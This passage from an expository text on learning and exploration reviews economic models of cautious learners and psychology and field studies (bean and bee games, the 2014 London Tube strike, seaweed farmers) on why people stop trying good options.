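Fudenberg and Mudekereza prove that a strong enough complexity cost can end the cycles between a safe and a risky action, leaving only the safe one. The result mainly requires two conditions. First, $\lambda$ must stay within fixed positive limits in any long-run balance that includes the risky action. Second, whenever the risky action looks at least as good as the safe one, the safe action's worst case must have higher entropy than the risky action's by at least some fixed amount. The cost must also stay below a ceiling, above which the opponent would put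 all the probability on a single outcome.

The diner's cycle fails the entropy condition. A meal at home has only one possible outcome, so its worst case is as simple as possible and the cost favours the Anchor. Fudenberg and Mudekereza exclude this case by assuming that every outcome is possible under every action. Suppose instead that a meal at home had two equally likely outcomes and she did not care which occurred. At $\lambda=0.41$, the worst case for the Anchor is almost exactly an even chance of a good meal, so the two worst cases would be about equally simple. She would still go to the Anchor on about 22% of evenings.

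Ending a cycle can raise or lower long-run payoffs. Fudenberg and Mudekereza show that it raises them when the safe action really is the best. A diner who ended the cycle by staying at home would gain 0.06 per evening if the Anchor's true figure were 0.3, and lose 0.06 if it were 0.9.

### Ambiguity aversion and experimentation

A learner may believe that one of its models is right and still dislike not knowing which one. Economists call this dislike *ambiguity aversion*. Battigalli, Francetich and colleagues (2019), in *Learning and self-confirming long-run biases*, analyse its effect on a learner that may be patient. If $R(a,\theta)$ is the expected utility of action $a$ under model $\theta$, and $\mu(\theta)$ the model's current probability, one version of their criterion for a single period is

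$$-\frac1k\log\sum_\theta\mu(\theta)\,e^{-kR(a,\theta)},$$

where a larger $k$ means more aversion. This has the same form as the robust-control value, but it penalizes disagreement between models instead of variation in outcomes. If all the models agree about an action's expected utility, the action carries no penalty. Hashidate considers a learner with both kinds of penalty and shows that they merge into a single robust-control penalty on the predictive distribution exactly when they are equally strong.

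In Battigalli and colleagues' main example, a third of the balls in an urn are black and the rest are yellow or green. In each period, the learner bets on black or yellow, gets 1 for a correct bet and sees only whether it has won. It gives equal probability to three models, in which the share of yellow balls is 2/3, 1/3 or 0. Bets on black and yellow therefore have the same expected utility, 1/3, but only a bet on yellow gives information about the models.

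A learner can always bet on black, or it can try yellow once and stay with it only after a win. Without ambiguity aversion, it prefers to try yellow if it cares about the future at all. With $k=1$, a first bet on yellow is worth only 0.297, and trying it is better only if the discount factor is above 0.35. With $k=10$, the first bet is worth 0.106 and the discount factor must be above 0.87. If two thirds of the balls are yellow, a learner that never tries yellow wins half as often as it could.

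Battigalli and colleagues prove a general version of this result. An action is ambiguous if the models the learner still considers possible predict different results for it. If a learner without ambiguity aversion would choose an unambiguous action, so would an averse learner with the same belief. When only one action is ambiguous, the averse learner gives it up at least as early as the other learner, and reaches the truly best action only if the other learner would too.

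Both learners have the same possible resting points in such problems, but ambiguity aversion makes the bad ones more likely. Battigalli and colleagues call these "certainty traps" because the learner knows the odds of the action it keeps choosing and so learns nothing more.

An ambiguity-averse learner would often pay more than others to be told which model is true. In these problems, however, it can learn only by taking the actions it dislikes. It may also turn down cheap information because it foresees that it won't act on what it learns. In a two-period variant of the urn, the yellow share is either 5/12 or 1/4, and a learner that bets on black can pay a small fee to see the colour of the ball. With $k=10$, the learner would like to commit to betting on yellow if it sees a yellow ball. But it foresees that, once it has seen one, it would value that bet at 0.321, less than the 0.333 from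 betting on black, so it doesn't pay the fee.

When several actions are ambiguous, ambiguity aversion can help the learner. Suppose a bold bet is worth 9 if conditions are good and 1 if they are bad, a cautious bet is worth 5 if they are good and 4 if they are bad, and not betting is worth 4.2 either way. Conditions are good, but the learner is myopic and starts with even odds. Without ambiguity aversion, it bets boldly, which in good conditions pays 10 with probability 0.9 and otherwise nothing. If it loses the first bet, its probability of good conditions falls to 0.1 and it stops betting forever. The chance that it ever stops, after the first bet or a later one, is about 11%. An ambiguity-averse learner with $k=1$ makes the cautious bet first, learns the conditions from the payoff, and bets boldly from then on.

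Battigalli and colleagues think that such cases, where the less ambiguous action is the more informative one, are unlikely in applications. If all actions give the same information, as they do for the diner's neighbour, an ambiguity-averse learner still ends up taking the best action.

### What remains when the penalty has gone

If the learner is correctly specified, both kinds of penalty disappear in the long run for the actions it keeps taking. Fudenberg and Mudekereza prove that the value the learner gives to any action it takes in a lasting share of periods converges to the true expected utility. This convergence depends on the complexity cost being proportional to $\lambda$, and a fixed cost could prevent it. In Battigalli and colleagues' account, the learner's aversion never fades, but its models come to make the same predictions about the actions it keeps taking, so the penalty on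 those actions disappears.

The two penalties have different effects on actions the learner has abandoned. Lanzani's $\lambda$ is a single number for all actions, so accurate forecasts at home also reduce the diner's fear of the Anchor, and she goes back. The penalty for ambiguity stays on an abandoned action because the models' predictions about it still differ. A learner that always bets on black will find yellow as unattractive after a thousand bets as it did at the start.

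Even if Lanzani's penalty fades, the learner may not return. After one bad meal at a good Bell, the diner with $\lambda=1$ values the Bell at 0.29. As $\lambda$ goes to zero, this value rises only to her ordinary forecast of 0.375, which is still less than she expects from the Anchor. Her belief then keeps her away, and only new evidence from the Bell could change it. A penalty can only shrink to zero, whereas a fading bonus would eventually send her back because its weight grows without limit.

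## People who stop trying an option

Psychologists and economists have found that some people give up good options, as the diner gives up the Bell. A Bayesian may do this after bad luck or because of a pessimistic prior. But people may also do it out of habit, because they overlook something in their data, or because they never consider the right hypothesis.

### The hot stove effect

Mark Twain observed that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) use this *hot stove effect* to explain why people and organizations often seem to avoid risk and resist change. They show that learners who simply repeat what has worked can appear to do both, though this behavior is usually attributed to character or culture.

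Suppose a safe activity always yields 0, and a risky one yields 1 or −1 with equal probability. People start with the risky activity and leave it for good once its average falls below zero. Half of them leave after one try, and 92% have left after a hundred. They care only about the average, though an observer might conclude that they dislike risk. They lose nothing by leaving, because the two activities are equally good on average. If the risky one is better, some unlucky people still leave it, like the 43% of learners who drop the better of two options in the earlier example.

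If sampling is the cause, the effect should disappear when people see the outcomes of the options they refuse.

### Beans that players had to eat

Fazio, Eiser and Shook (2004), in *Attitude Formation Through Exploration*, tested this with a computer game in which students had to survive on a planet of beans. The beans varied in shape and number of speckles. Eating a good bean added 10 units of energy, and eating a bad one took 10 away. Students who refused a bean did not find out whether it was good or bad. After seeing each of 36 beans three times, they classified beans as good or bad without feedback. The 88 students in the first experiment correctly classified 77% of the bad beans but only 61% of the good ones.

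Fazio and colleagues ran a second experiment, with 208 students, to check whether the gap between good and bad beans arose because losses are easier to remember. One group also learned what each refused bean would have done. The gap disappeared in that group but remained large in the other, so missing data caused it, rather than better memory for losses.

Students in both groups also had a bias toward calling unfamiliar beans bad, regardless of feedback. When a new bean was equally similar to known good and bad ones, they called it bad 57% of the time. Sampling does not explain this bias, though a pessimistic prior could.

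In *Connectionist Simulation of Attitude Learning*, Eiser, Fazio and colleagues (2003) trained a small neural network on the same beans. With feedback on every bean, it made no mistakes. When it learned only from the beans it chose to "eat", it identified almost all the bad beans but only 70% of the good ones. The network had no special sensitivity to losses, so the asymmetry can arise without one.

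Fazio and colleagues also planted false beliefs. They gave 75 students a note, supposedly from a successful earlier player, saying either that round beans with few speckles were good or that they were bad. Students who wrongly believed these beans were good ate them at first, but by the fourth of 15 encounters they avoided them as often as students who had received a true warning. Most students who wrongly believed the beans were bad kept avoiding them, so they never learned that the beans were good.

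A Bayesian could have done the same, but only if she trusted the note very strongly. Suppose she thinks that all beans of this kind have the same effect. If she tries one, she loses 10 units of energy if the note is right, but gains 10 units on each of the 15 encounters if it is wrong. Ignoring the game's upper limit on energy, trying one is worthwhile if she thinks the note has more than a 1 in 16 chance of being wrong. The students had some reason to trust the note that much, because a second supposed player had confirmed its advice.

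### A trap that needs no bad luck

A *learning trap* is a false belief that lasts despite extensive experience. *The limits of learning* (Rich and Gureckis, 2018) found that people fall into such traps by paying attention to too few features. Later researchers used a similar task, in which participants collect honey from cartoon bees. The bees differ in their legs, wings and body pattern, and one of these features is irrelevant. For example, a bee might be dangerous only if it has two legs and a dotted body. Approaching a safe bee earns 1 point, approaching a dangerous one loses 3, and avoiding a bee earns nothing.

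In this example, participants in the trap avoid every bee with two legs, or every bee with a dotted body. They never lose points, but they miss a third of the safe bees and never see the outcomes that would refute their rule.

Liu, Newell and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Relationship Between Early Experience, Selective Attention, and the Formation of Learning Traps*, gave this task to 456 people. Some found out the category of every bee, while others found out only the categories of the bees they approached. The researchers also varied the order of the first 24 bees. The table shows which rule participants followed in a final test after 96 learning trials. Participants not counted in the table followed neither rule.

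| Feedback | Order of early bees | Correct two-feature rule | One-feature trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every bee | Random | 72% | 5% |
| Every bee | One safe kind held back until after the dangerous bees | 72% | 8% |
| Every bee | All safe kinds before the dangerous bees | 84% | 4% |
| Approached bees only | Random | 48% | 21% |
| Approached bees only | One safe kind held back until after the dangerous bees | 40% | 43% |
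| Approached bees only | All safe kinds before the dangerous bees | 54% | 29% |

Much of this is consistent with Bayesian learning. Bayes' rule gives the same posterior regardless of the order of the data, and when people got full feedback, order had little effect on how many fell into the trap. With partial feedback, an early loss can change what a person approaches, and therefore what data they get. Holding back one safe kind doubled the share of people in the trap.

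The last row fits less well. Participants who approached the early bees in that condition earned points from every safe kind before they met a dangerous one. They also knew that a bee's features perfectly predicted its category and that this would not change. If most participants approached those bees, many of the 29% in the trap were following a rule that contradicted their earlier experience, which suggests inattention or forgetting.

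To stay in the trap, a Bayesian would also need a strong prior belief that the avoided kind of bee is dangerous. With 24 bees of that kind still to come, risking 3 points to test one is worthwhile if the chance that the kind is safe is above one in nine. Rich and Gureckis explain the trap by saying that people prefer simple rules and stop attending to other features once a rule seems to work.

Judging by the majority of their choices, Rich and Gureckis's participants who saw only the outcomes of the options they chose attended to one feature, while those who saw all outcomes attended to both (Becker Friedman Institute slides, 2025). This does not establish whether neglecting a feature or failing to explore came first. Neglecting a feature can stop people from exploring, but people who see no surprising outcomes also have little reason to look at a second feature.

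Replications in 2021 and 2023 reproduced the basic finding. In the 2023 replication, Ostrowski and colleagues repeated Rich and Gureckis's first experiment and found a slightly smaller difference between the feedback conditions, 0.46 standard deviations compared with 0.60 in the original.

### What gets people out of the trap

Rich and Gureckis tried giving each bee unique features, making outcomes partly random and hiding some features. Hayes, Young and colleagues (2025) report in *Overcoming Learning Traps Through Social Learning* that these changes either failed to make the trap less common or made learning worse overall. More practice hardly helps either. In a similar task, fewer than 5% of the people who fell into the trap early escaped it later, despite many more trials.

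Hayes and colleagues had more success by letting people watch someone else. Participants learned alone, saw 32 decisions, but not their outcomes, by a supposed earlier player, and then continued alone. In the first experiment, with 174 participants, nearly 40% of trapped learners who watched a player using the correct rule later discovered it. Of those who watched a player using the same faulty rule as they did, 93% kept it.

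In the second experiment, with 150 participants, some trapped learners watched a player in the opposite trap. For example, a learner who avoided two-legged bees watched a player who avoided dotted ones. About 30% of these learners then found the correct rule. The player approached some bees that the learners avoided, which gave the learners a reason to try those bees. They could not have found the rule by copying the player, because the player's rule was also wrong.

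A Bayesian would respond in this way, because another player's choices are evidence about what that player has learned. Participants who already knew the correct rule almost always kept it after watching a player with a worse one, which also makes sense because they had seen for themselves that the bees this player avoided were safe. It is harder to explain why most trapped learners stayed trapped. Some may not have noticed that the other player's rule differed from their own, since 30% of those who watched such a player in the first experiment failed to recognize the difference.

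### Commuters who had to change route

On 5 and 6 February 2014, a strike closed 171 of the London Underground's 270 stations for at least part of the time. In *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015) used travel-card records to follow 18,113 regular morning commuters before, during and after the strike.

Of these, 6,946 had made exactly the same journey every working day before the strike. Larcom and colleagues found that, a week after the strike ended, the share making a different journey was 5.4 percentage points higher among those who had changed their journey during the strike than among those who hadn't. These extra switchers had presumably found a better journey, since all the old routes were open again.

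People who changed route during the strike may have been more willing to change anyway. Comparing commuters whose usual station had closed with everyone else avoids this problem, because commuters did not choose which stations closed. The difference between the two groups was 2.6 points, which probably understates the effect because commuters who lost only a connecting station count as unaffected.

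Commuters who changed their journey during the strike later cut their travel time by about 20 seconds each way, compared with those who hadn't. This average includes those who went back to their old route. The saving adds up to about ten hours over four years, while their journeys during the strike took only 4.5 minutes longer than usual. Larcom and colleagues calculate that, for a commuter searching optimally, a one-day trial of the most promising untried route would be worth making unless it cost more than £380. They consider such a high cost implausible and conclude that people experiment too little. The published version of 2017 makes the slightly more cautious claim that search costs "alone are unlikely to explain the suboptimal behavior".

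The £380 figure depends on a survey-based estimate of how much people dislike commuting, and on the assumption that commuters expected the gains that Larcom and colleagues observed. A Bayesian who expected smaller gains could reasonably have stayed on the old route. The Underground map may have encouraged such low expectations, because it badly distorts distances. The strike had a larger effect on commuters in areas where the map is more distorted, which suggests that false beliefs contributed.

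Commuters could have looked up journey times online with almost no effort. A Bayesian who thought a better route might exist would probably have done so, unless she cared mainly about things a journey planner doesn't show, such as crowding. Habit can explain why people never looked, but it explains less well why many afterwards tried several routes before settling on one.

### Farmers who overlooked their own data

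The diner lacks data about the Bell, but people can also fail to learn from data they have. Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein (2014), in *Learning Through Noticing*, studied seaweed farmers, who grow each crop from small cuttings called pods. The sample was 232 farmers in Bali, according to J-PAL's *The Impact of Information Provision on Farmer Decision Making in Indonesia*. The farmers saw how each harvest turned out but paid no attention to the size of their pods. Field trials suggested that these sizes were far from the best.

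The farmers changed their methods only after the researchers gave them summaries that pointed out the relationships they had overlooked. Access to the trial data alone had not changed what they did.

A Bayesian who had already taken in the data would learn nothing from a summary of it, so the farmers' response to the summaries is strong evidence of inattention. The summaries may also have persuaded farmers because experts had singled out pod size as important. In Hanna and colleagues' model, people learn only about what they choose to notice. A farmer who doubts that pod size matters does not record it, and so never sees evidence that it does. His choice of what to notice limits what he learns, as the diner's choice of restaurant does, except that the farmer misses information that is in front of him.

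### Telling the explanations apart

Researchers can separate these explanations by giving people different kinds of help.

| Reason for avoiding a good option | Effect of seeing its outcomes for free | Effect of a summary of data already seen |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic beliefs, with Bayesian updating | The person changes if the outcomes are good enough | None |
| Inattention | Little, unless the outcomes draw attention to what the person overlooked | The person changes |
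| Habit | Little, unless something interrupts the routine | Little |
| Too narrow a set of hypotheses | The person may settle on another wrong model | None, unless it suggests a new hypothesis |

In the bean and bee experiments, showing people the outcomes of options they had not chosen corrected most of the mistakes that came from avoiding those options. Most people's hypotheses were therefore broad enough to include the right answer. The strike is harder to interpret because it gave commuters new information and interrupted their routine at the same time. A clearer test would tell some commuters about a faster route and make others use a different route for a day. If information alone led just as many people to switch, false beliefs rather than habit would explain why they had kept to the slower route.

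Varying how often people expect to face the same choice would also help distinguish Bayesian learning from habit. A patient Bayesian tries a doubtful option more readily when she can use what she learns many times, whereas someone acting from habit should not. Hayes and colleagues suggest asking learners how confident they are in their rule before they watch someone else, and predict that the least confident of the trapped learners will be the most likely to change.
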